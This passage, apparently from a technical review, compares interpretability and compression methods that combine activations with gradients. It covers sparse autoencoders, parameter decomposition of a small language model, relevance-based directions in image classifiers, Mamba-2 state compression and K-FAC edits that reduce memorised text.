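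The main comparisons used autoencoders with 15,360 features, trained on a GPT-2 layer with 768 coordinates. The gradient version reconstructed the activations about as accurately as an ordinary TopK autoencoder, and running GPT-2 on its reconstructions increased the loss slightly less. With 32 active features per token, 34% of the gradient version's features were dead, meaning they had stopped activating, compared with 43% for ordinary TopK.

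The clearest gain was in steering. Olmo and colleagues added individual feature directions to the activations and measured the change in the probability of the tokens each direction pointed towards. The average increase was more than five times as large with the gradient version as with ordinary TopK features, and the probabilities of other tokens changed less. The strongest features of each kind had about the same effect, but the gradient version had a higher average because it had fewer features with no effect, which a sensitivity measure should remove. Three human raters found the two kinds similarly easy to interpret.

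The improvement in loss is harder to judge because the gradient depends on the token that actually comes next. The selection of features therefore uses information the model doesn't have when it makes its prediction, which may make the rebuilt activations look slightly better than they should. When the model predicts a token with near certainty, the gradient almost vanishes and the method behaves like an ordinary TopK autoencoder. The method would probably still combine colour and shape, since it is under the same pressure to use as few active features as possible.

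Another option is to train the autoencoder to preserve the model's output directly. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found that autoencoders trained this way needed fewer features than ones trained on a single layer's activations to reach the same performance. But in the steering tests of Olmo and colleagues, the gradient version outperformed the end-to-end one. Preserving the output with few features evidently doesn't guarantee that each feature has a strong effect of its own.

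### Decomposing the weights

The weights determine what a network computes, so some researchers decompose them instead of the activations. Suppose that in the three-feature example a weight matrix W, with columns w₁, w₂ and w₃, maps the features into the plane. Singular value decomposition splits W into only two components because its rank is two. But W is also the sum of three matrices that each keep one column and set the others to zero. When only feature 1 is present, the network needs only the matrix that contains w₁.

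Attribution-based parameter decomposition, the method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, searches for components that add up to the original weights. Each input should need as few components as possible, and each component should be simple, which in practice means low rank. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network with only the k most important components and trains them to reproduce the original output.

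A component matters on an input only if the activations vary along the directions it reads and the output responds to the directions it writes. The method checks both conditions together on each input, whereas joint PCA averages them separately. In the network with five features in two dimensions, the method found all five. Its components had an average cosine of 0.998 to the true directions but were about 11% too short. It also found 100 separate functions in a network with 50 neurons.

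But each component was as large as the whole network, and the results depended heavily on choosing the right k. Gradients can also underestimate a component's importance when an attention pattern is saturated. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed all three problems. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents uvᵀ, where v reads from the activations and u writes the result. A small network assigns each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 for each input. During training, the method multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay nearly the same, while a penalty pushes g towards 0.

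An unimportant subcomponent must therefore be removable in whole or in part, and in any combination with other unimportant ones. Two subcomponents with opposite effects might cancel, so that removing both would leave the output unchanged but removing only one would change it. The method counts both as important. On the five-feature network, the average cosine rose to 1.000 and the lengths were within about 1% of the correct values.

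In the network with 50 neurons, the earlier attribution-based decomposition had split the output weights into about 100 components, one for each function. The newer stochastic method found a single component of rank 50, which Bushnaq and colleagues considered more accurate. It split this component into 50 subcomponents that were all active together and did not align with any particular basis. The ambiguity in the basis is harmless here because the network uses the whole matrix at once and there are no separate features to find.

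This also addresses the example of the MLP that rotates a curve. A transcoder can keep dividing the curve into smaller features, but the components of a weight decomposition must add up to the original weights. So a rotation that the network uses on every input should remain one component, whatever the shape of the data.

Some of these methods still use gradients. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes local loss landscape decomposition, which looks for sparsely active directions in the weights that can reconstruct the gradient on each input. Unlike M, it keeps the inputs separate, so it could in principle distinguish three features in a plane from five.

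### Goodfire's decomposition of a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) scaled weight decomposition to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Randomly removing subcomponents may miss the most damaging combinations, so they also trained against an adversary that uses gradients to search for them. The decomposition allowed for 38,912 subcomponents but used only about 10,000, of which an average of 205 were needed at each token position.

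A test for splitting varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number. The number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the dictionary size. This is good evidence that the number of subcomponents in use reflects the network more than the method's settings. In tests where a language model had to pick out the one input that didn't belong, the subcomponents were about as coherent as transcoder features, provided subcomponents with very low importance were ignored.

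The decomposition was far from exact. Keeping only the subcomponents marked as important raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the loss the original model had after 12% of its training compute. The adversary could also find harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents. The divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320, compared with 67 when every weight matrix was set to zero. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible attack, but expect much better robustness to be achievable.

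The adversary also affected which explanations looked convincing. For the prompt "The princess lost", a search with adversarial testing found 150 subcomponents needed to predict "her". Without adversarial testing, such searches produced much smaller graphs that often looked easy to interpret but often predicted the chosen word with nearly 100% accuracy, far better than the original model. These searches had found weights that could do the task, but had not shown how the original model did it. Researchers who look for important directions by removing everything else face the same risk.

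Bushnaq and colleagues also used the decomposition to edit the model. They chose a subcomponent that was active at the start of emoticons and changed its writing vector so that the model would complete them with an "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked but had some side effects on other text. They compared it with LoRA, a standard method that fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights. At the same success rate, LoRA trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the edit. LoRA trained on only 10 examples still had fewer side effects on the surrounding text, but more on text in general. They chose this task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, so other edits may be harder.

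## Combining activations and gradients to explain predictions and compress models

Some methods for explaining individual predictions and compressing networks also combine activations with gradients. Their results are easier to score than the features found by an interpretability method, because we can test whether an explanation identifies the parts of the input that the prediction depends on, and whether a compressed network keeps its accuracy. There are several ways to combine activations and gradients, and they can produce different directions.

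### Relevant directions in image classifiers

An attribution method divides a classifier's score for a class, such as "basketball", among the pixels of a photograph and displays the result as a heatmap. The heatmap shows where the evidence is, but it mixes the different reasons for the prediction. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) first splits the score among directions in a hidden layer, then traces each direction's share back to the pixels.

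Their first method is principal relevant component analysis (PRCA). For one image, the relevance of a unit direction v is

(vᵀa)(vᵀc),

where a is the activation vector and c, the context vector, describes how the class score responds to the activations. In the simplest version c is the gradient of the score, and for integrated gradients it is the average slope. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score backwards through the network by fixed rules and divides each neuron's share by its activation. If a set of perpendicular directions spans the layer, their relevances add up to aᵀc, the total that the attribution method assigned to the layer.

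PRCA looks for the k perpendicular directions with the largest total relevance, averaged over images of a class. The average relevance of v is vᵀE[acᵀ]v. Only the symmetric part of the matrix affects this number, so the solution is the top k eigenvectors of

E[acᵀ + caᵀ].

If c equals a, this is ordinary uncentred PCA. Unlike variance, relevance can be negative, which happens when the activations along v lower the class score. PRCA therefore ranks directions the network doesn't use near the bottom, and those that mostly lower the score below them.

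Chormai and colleagues tested a single PRCA direction per class on 50 classes from ImageNet and seven from Places365, a dataset of scene photographs. For each class they used 10,000 activation vectors from 500 training images. They drew a heatmap from the direction's relevance, removed patches of the image from most to least relevant, and filled the gaps using the surrounding pixels. If the heatmap is right, the class score should fall quickly. The table gives the area under the curve of the class score as patches are removed, so lower is better.

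| Network and attribution method | PRCA | PCA | Random direction | All directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (TorchVision), LRP | 5.36 | 7.92 | 9.28 | 5.97 |
| VGG16 (NetDissect), LRP | 4.91 | 6.45 | 8.22 | 4.98 |
| NFNet-F0, LRP | 3.84 | 6.64 | 5.46 | 3.75 |
| VGG16 (TorchVision), Shapley values | 5.75 | 6.07 | 8.82 | 5.30 |
| VGG16 (NetDissect), Shapley values | 5.56 | 5.85 | 8.06 | 4.98 |
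| ResNet18 on Places365, LRP | 3.80 | 3.89 | 4.81 | 3.60 |

PRCA beat PCA in every row, but by a wide margin only in the first three. With Shapley values, another attribution method, the gap was about as large as the error bars, and on ResNet18 it was well within them. On NFNet-F0, PCA's leading direction did worse than a random one.

In the first two rows, a single PRCA direction produced a slightly better heatmap than the whole layer. The researchers attribute this to negative relevance in the other directions, which hides parts of the image that matter a little. The classifier always ran on its full activations, so the test measures heatmap quality, not whether the network could recognise a basketball from one direction.

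A second method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis, divides the layer into several perpendicular subspaces. Its objective rewards subspaces that are highly relevant on some images and penalises divisions that leave one subspace with little relevance. For "basketball", four subspaces picked out the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. Because the objective depends on the strongest individual examples, it can separate directions that have the same average relevance. No method based only on averages of products can do this.

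Chormai and colleagues compared this with a version that used the activations in place of the context vector. In a similar patch-removal test on the TorchVision VGG16 with LRP, the score was 2.81 with the network's response, 3.20 without it, and 4.07 for random subspaces. On NFNet-F0, both versions scored 1.96. Looking at individual examples accounted for much of the improvement, while using the network's response added a smaller amount in some networks and nothing in another.

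### Why PRCA and joint PCA can disagree

PRCA multiplies each activation vector by the response on the same input and then averages the products. Joint PCA averages the squares of the activations and of the gradients separately, and then multiplies the two averages. The two methods can give opposite results even for a linear target.

Take the three-neuron layer again, with F = a₁ − a₂ + 10a₃. The gradient is g = (1, −1, 10) on every input. If we centre the activations, their average is zero, so

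E[(a − ā)gᵀ] = E[a − ā]gᵀ = 0.

Every direction then has an average relevance of zero. The joint score, gᵀSg = 1, equals the whole variance of F. The cross-covariance does not capture the effect because inputs that raise F cancel inputs that lower it.

PRCA doesn't centre the activations, which avoids the zero but means that it explains F's average value rather than its variation. The mean activation vector is (4, 4, 5), and PRCA's leading direction is about (0.35, 0.24, 0.91), mostly the third neuron. This direction has a relevance of 63 and a second has −13, for a total of 50, the average value of F. In joint PCA, the third neuron has no role in the feature's writing vector because that neuron never varies. Both results are sensible, since the third neuron keeps F near 50 while the difference between the first two moves it between 49 and 51.

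For a nonlinear target, the centred cross-covariance can be nonzero. If F = a²/2 and a has mean zero, the gradient is a, so the average of activation times gradient is the variance of a. More generally, for centred, normally distributed activations, the cross-covariance equals S times the average matrix of second derivatives of F, by Stein's lemma. The cross-covariance therefore measures the curvature of F and misses the linear part of the response.

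PRCA has an advantage over joint PCA when context determines whether an activation matters. In the earlier gate example, F = ga, the product of the activation a and the slope is zero on every input, so PRCA correctly assigns zero relevance to a, while joint PCA gives it a positive score.

However, PRCA's ranking depends on the units of the activations, because a change of coordinates preserves the eigenvalues of E[acᵀ] but not those of the symmetrised matrix. PRCA is probably better for explaining why a particular class got a high score, and joint PCA for finding what makes a network's output differ between inputs.

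### Choosing the width of a layer

In *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests*, Hamadouche and Hussain (2026) used joint scores to choose the width of each layer in a network. They trained two fully connected image classifiers, one on MNIST (handwritten digits) with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and one on CIFAR-10 with hidden layers of 2,048, 1,024, 1,024 and 512 neurons. For each layer they computed the activation covariance S, the gradient covariance M with the logits as the target, and the matrix S^(1/2)MS^(1/2). They then counted how many eigenvectors of each matrix they needed to keep 99.99% of the sum of its eigenvalues.

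They checked the three counts by projecting the trained networks' hidden layers onto the directions they kept and measuring accuracy without retraining.

| Matrix used | Directions, MNIST | Accuracy, MNIST | Directions, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 1,024 | 96.60% | 4,608 | 54.45% |
| Activation covariance | 998 | 96.60% | 4,319 | 54.53% |
| Gradient covariance | 661 | 96.60% | 2,199 | 54.52% |
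| Both | 277 | 96.00% | 1,339 | 53.71% |

The joint ranking kept far fewer directions and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. This doesn't show that its directions were better, because the three rankings kept different numbers of directions. PCA might also have reached 96% with 277 directions.

Part of the reduction comes from the counting rule, which counts the axes needed to reach 99.99% of the total. Suppose the variances and the squared slopes along successive axes are both 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on. Each list alone requires four axes, but their products are 1, 0.01, 0.0001 and so on, which require two. In the last hidden layer, the gradient and joint counts could not exceed ten, because a single matrix maps that layer to ten logits.

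Hamadouche and Hussain also departed from joint PCA by projecting orthogonally, rather than obliquely, onto the space spanned by the writing vectors. Using the 277 directions with an oblique projection might have reduced accuracy less.

A projected network still stores all the original weights, so the researchers trained smaller networks from scratch, using the joint counts as layer widths (114, 90, 63 and 10 for MNIST). The MNIST network had 73% fewer parameters and an accuracy of 95.45%, compared with 96.60% for the original, a difference of 23 of the 2,000 test images. The CIFAR-10 network had 83% fewer parameters, ran about three times as fast and scored 54.44%, compared with 54.45% for the original.

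The new networks reused only the layer widths of the old ones, so their results are little evidence about the directions. They are also weak evidence for the widths, because Hamadouche and Hussain did not train a network with the same number of neurons spread evenly over the layers, or one with widths from the activation or gradient counts. Many smaller networks might have done as well on CIFAR-10, because the original seems to have been overfitting. Its cross-entropy loss on test images was 1.74, compared with 1.52 for the new network. On MNIST, a linear classifier with no hidden layers already reached 90.7% accuracy.

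The paper's most useful comparison involves no retraining. Projecting the layers onto joint directions kept accuracy at 96.0% for the MNIST network and 53.7% for the CIFAR-10 network. A standard pruning method that removed whole neurons to reach the same layer widths left them with 34.5% and 11.4%, the latter close to guessing. The information the networks need is evidently spread over combinations of neurons. PCA directions also combine neurons, though, so crediting the gradients would still require a comparison with PCA at equal width.

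*From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) uses a similar product to explain how a network handles a single input, but replaces the activation covariance with BBᵀ, where B holds the derivatives of the hidden neurons with respect to the input. BBᵀ measures how far small changes to the input could move each neuron, rather than how much the neuron varies across real data. In a network with six hidden neurons, the square root of the leading eigenvalue was 0.198 at one input and 0.060 at another where many neurons were almost switched off.

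His examples are too small to show whether the method is useful, and one exposes a weakness. When the input is a single number, BBᵀ has rank one, so the leading eigenvector of the product is always B scaled to length one. The resulting ranking of neurons depends only on how strongly they respond to the input. Their effect on the output changes only the eigenvalue.

### Compressing the memory of Mamba-2

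Mamba-2 is a language model architecture that replaces attention with a memory of fixed size, called the state. It belongs to a family called state space models, whose equations come from control engineering, so balanced truncation carries over more directly than it does to a transformer. For each head (a part of a layer with its own state), the update at token t is

Hₜ = αₜHₜ₋₁ + xₜBₜᵀ, with output yₜ = HₜCₜ,

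apart from a term that bypasses the state. Hₜ is the state, αₜ makes old information fade, xₜ is the new information, Bₜ determines where in the state it goes, and Cₜ determines what the layer takes out. The state has 128 channels, and in the model with 1.3 billion parameters it occupies about 100 megabytes, which the hardware has to load and store for every new token.

The output is linear in the state, so its gradient with respect to the state is Cₜ. Researchers can therefore measure sensitivity during a forward pass, without backpropagation. However, they measure only the effect on the layer's immediate output, not the effects on later tokens or later layers.

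*GHOST* (Menezes and Kyrillidis, 2026) multiplies each channel's squared value by the corresponding squared entry of Cₜ at each token, averages the products over tokens, and removes the channels with the lowest averages. Multiplying before averaging avoids the problem in the gate example. But *GHOST* scores one channel at a time, so it can't detect a combination of channels that matters.

Their ablation on the 1.3-billion-parameter model is one of the few direct comparisons of activations and gradients, alone and together, on a language model. They used each score to remove the same share of channels, then measured perplexity, which was 13.17 for the full model.

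| Channels removed | State values only | Output sensitivity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.26 | 13.37 | 13.24 |
| 30% | 13.64 | 14.23 | 13.51 |
| 50% | 14.56 | 16.16 | 14.23 |
| 70% | 16.71 | 19.83 | 16.16 |
| 90% | 2,158 | 33.12 | 25.07 |

The combined score did best at every level. Up to 70%, it was only slightly better than the state values alone, and sensitivity alone was clearly the worst of the three. At 90%, the state values alone failed completely, probably because the last few channels they kept were very active but had little influence on the output.

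With half the channels removed, random selection gave a perplexity of 17.77 and selection by weight size gave 29.34. Menezes and Kyrillidis reported 13.94 for Taylor pruning, which uses backpropagated gradients to estimate each channel's effect on the loss. That would be slightly better than pruning with their own score, but the figure may be wrong. In *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression*, Shang, Cao and Han (2026) reran the released code and got 539. They suspect that the original run had not removed the channels.

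Shang, Cao and Han used directions instead of single channels. They averaged BₜBₜᵀ and CₜCₜᵀ over 4,096 tokens and computed the directions with the highest joint scores from the two resulting matrices. Because αₜ multiplies every channel by the same number, rotating the state onto these directions does not change the model's output, and only dropping some of the directions introduces an error. On the smallest model, 32 joint directions kept 96.6% of the total joint score in a typical layer, while the best 32 single channels kept 70.0%.

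They also tested each signal alone, with everything else the same. The table shows how much perplexity rose when they kept 32 of the 128 directions.

| Model size | Both | Bₜ only | Cₜ only | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 25.4% | 28.6% | 34.7% | diverged |
| 370 million | 20.3% | 22.5% | 60.1% | 240% |
| 780 million | 9.0% | 12.6% | 12.7% | 348% |
| 1.3 billion | 22.7% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 206% |

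Using both signals together again did best, beating the better single signal by 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points. With 64 directions, the lead was less than one point on three models, and on the fourth Cₜ alone was ahead by 0.1. These margins are small compared with the effect of changing the calibration text. When Shang and colleagues computed the joint directions for the smallest model from different passages, its rise at 32 directions went from 25.4% to 33.1%. All three methods used the same passages, which makes the comparison fairer, but repeating it on several samples would have made it more convincing.

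The individual directions were also unstable. Some turned by as much as 90 degrees between calibration samples. The 64-dimensional subspace was more consistent, overlapping by 76% to 91%, compared with 50% for random subspaces, and the perplexity changed much less than the directions did. This is expected if many directions have nearly equal scores. The leading direction was stable but uninformative. It held about 90% of the state's energy and mostly pointed along the average of Bₜ, much like the massive activations in transformers.

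The gains over other methods were larger. Halving the state raised perplexity by an average of 0.8 across five models with joint directions, compared with 1.6 with GHOST. With only a quarter of the state kept, one model's perplexity was 21.6 with joint directions and 460 with GHOST.

Joint scores were even more useful for deciding how many directions each layer should get. Shang and colleagues fixed the total number of directions and gave more to layers where dropping them would lose more of the joint score. They tested whether the model could repeat a five-digit number hidden in a passage. With the state reduced to a quarter of its size, models with this allocation kept 77% of their original accuracy, compared with 5% when every layer had the same number of directions and about 1% with GHOST. When they shuffled the per-layer counts among the layers, accuracy never rose above about 3%.

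Perplexity hardly reflects this difference, so a study that reports only perplexity could miss the loss of an ability. In the smallest model, two allocations had perplexities of 29.2 and 28.7, but the first recalled the number 8% of the time and the second 52%.

Like Hamadouche and Hussain, Shang and colleagues project perpendicularly onto the chosen subspace, so neither study tests the slanted projection that gives joint PCA its guarantee. The classical error bound for balanced truncation doesn't apply to Mamba-2 either, because the model's equations change with the input. Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, truncated models during training, mainly simpler ones whose equations stay fixed. Models that started large and shrank performed better than models trained at the smaller size from the start. This suggests that,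 at least in that setting, choosing which directions to keep can preserve performance that the right width alone does not.

### Pairs of directions in the weights

Activations and gradients can also be used to rank parts of a weight matrix. K-FAC, the factored approximation behind LIB's derivation, describes the curvature of the loss around a weight matrix W with a matrix G for the activations entering W and a matrix K, here for the gradients of the loss at W's output. Let vⱼ be an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue μⱼ, and uᵢ an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue κᵢ. The weight direction uᵢvⱼᵀ reads from vⱼ and writes to uᵢ, and its estimated curvature is κᵢμⱼ. This curvature is high only if the incoming activations are large along vⱼ and the loss is sensitive to changes along uᵢ.

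Any weight matrix is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by a coefficient qᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ. Merullo and colleagues, who ran the earlier experiment on memorised text in OLMo-2 7B, kept the directions with the highest curvature and set the other coefficients to zero. They estimated G and K from about 20 million tokens. To compute the gradients, they sampled the next token from the model's predictions, so they needed no labels.

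Setting a coefficient to zero raises the loss by roughly ½κᵢμⱼqᵢⱼ², so the effect of removing a direction depends on its coefficient as well as its curvature. Removing a direction with curvature 4 and coefficient 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.02, while removing one with curvature 1 and coefficient 1 raises it by about 0.5. Ranking by curvature alone makes sense for this experiment because the aim was to keep the directions that many inputs share, not to minimize the increase in loss.

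After the edit, the model kept 93% to 99% of its original accuracy on questions it could answer from a text in the prompt, but only 74% to 86% on questions that required it to remember the fact. Accuracy fell most on rare facts, with a 78% drop in naming a company's chief executive. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but then made an arithmetic error, adding 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

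The baselines are needed to tell whether activations and gradients were responsible for the result. One was the singular value decomposition of the weights, which uses no data. Another was BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to remove.

| Edit to OLMo-2 7B | Training passages recited | Historical quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
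| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Singular values of the weights | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

On this model, K-FAC was no better overall than removing the smallest singular values. But the version with 1 billion parameters recited fewer of the quotations after the K-FAC edit (27.7%) than after the other edit (39.6%). In an image classifier trained with some deliberately wrong labels, both edits cut the share of wrong labels it reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%, but K-FAC restored the correct label more often (66.5% versus 58.9%).

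Merullo and colleagues suggest that the singular vectors of the weights may happen to line up with the directions of high curvature. If so, the weights already reflect much of what the activations and gradients would add. The researchers tuned the layers and cutoffs separately for each method and did not try an edit based on G or K alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much each signal contributes.

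### Low-rank compression of transformers

The cost formula for one coefficient also applies to a change in the whole matrix. If W becomes W′, the estimated rise in the loss is half of

‖K^(1/2)(W − W′)G^(1/2)‖²,

the sum of the squared entries of the matrix inside. To compress W, one looks for the matrix W′ of rank r that makes this as small as possible. A matrix of rank r can be stored as two thin matrices, which saves memory when r is small. The best W′ comes from whitening W on both sides, taking the singular value decomposition of K^(1/2)WG^(1/2), keeping the top r singular values and undoing the whitening.

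This compression method is joint PCA in another form. The squared singular values are the eigenvalues of G^(1/2)(WᵀKW)G^(1/2). WᵀKW is the gradient covariance M of the activations entering W, with the loss as the target, so these eigenvalues are joint scores, except that G is not centred. If K is invertible, the compressed matrix is W applied to the joint PCA reconstruction of its input, including the slanted projection. Tests of this method are therefore tests of joint PCA on language models.

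Activation-aware methods such as SVD-LLM, the usual alternative to joint PCA, minimise the error in the layer's output, ‖(W − W′)G^(1/2)‖². This is the same problem as joint PCA with K replaced by the identity matrix, or equivalently joint PCA with Wa as the target. Unlike PCA on the activations, it takes W into account. The practical question is whether measuring sensitivity at the loss works better than measuring it at the layer's output.

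*Generalized Fisher-Weighted SVD* (2025) tested the two-sided version on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, removing 5% to 50% of the parameters. The method substantially outperformed FWSVD, which weights W by gradient information alone, and ASVD, which rescales each input channel according to its activations. Neither is a strong baseline. ASVD uses one number per channel, whereas SVD-LLM uses the full matrix G, so the improvement over ASVD could come from better use of the activations rather than from the gradients.

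Gradient information alone does poorly here too, as in the Mamba-2 ablations, where sensitivity alone was usually the weakest of the three options. According to *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* (2026), FWSVD trails the activation-aware methods because its objective contains no signal from the forward pass and because it gives all the weights in a row of W the same importance. It does the latter because there is no closed-form solution when each weight has its own importance. AIR therefore starts from an activation-aware method and adds a backward signal.

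Adding gradients also makes the estimates noisier. *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026) says that activation-based methods are robust but don't account for the loss, and that gradient-based methods are unstable in large models because they have too few samples. Earlier methods fitted K and G to the gradient of a whole passage, which gives one sample per passage. The paper instead averages over individual tokens, so a passage of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 samples. LIB's gradient estimates for GPT-2 had a similar problem.

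*Beyond Variance* (2026) compresses activations instead of weights, and combines the signals differently. It argues that PCA keeps high-variance directions that mostly carry syntax and loses low-variance directions that carry facts. To keep the latter, it solves

XMXᵀv = λSv,

where X is the average of agᵀ, g is here the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, and S and M are uncentred averages. X is the same kind of cross-covariance that PRCA uses, so it also vanishes when the activations are centred and the gradient is constant.

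Using the loss as the target creates another problem. Suppose the activations affect the loss only through one weight matrix W, as in the hidden layer of an MLP block. By the chain rule, X is then the transpose of the average gradient of the loss with respect to W, multiplied by W. Training pushes that average gradient towards zero, so in a well-trained model X may consist largely of sampling noise and the effects of weight decay. The joint score avoids this by squaring the gradients before averaging them.

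Including a gradient term also does not guarantee that the model will retain facts. Merullo and colleagues used a ranking that included gradients, but rare facts were still among the first things the model lost, probably because averaging lowers the scores of directions that few inputs use.
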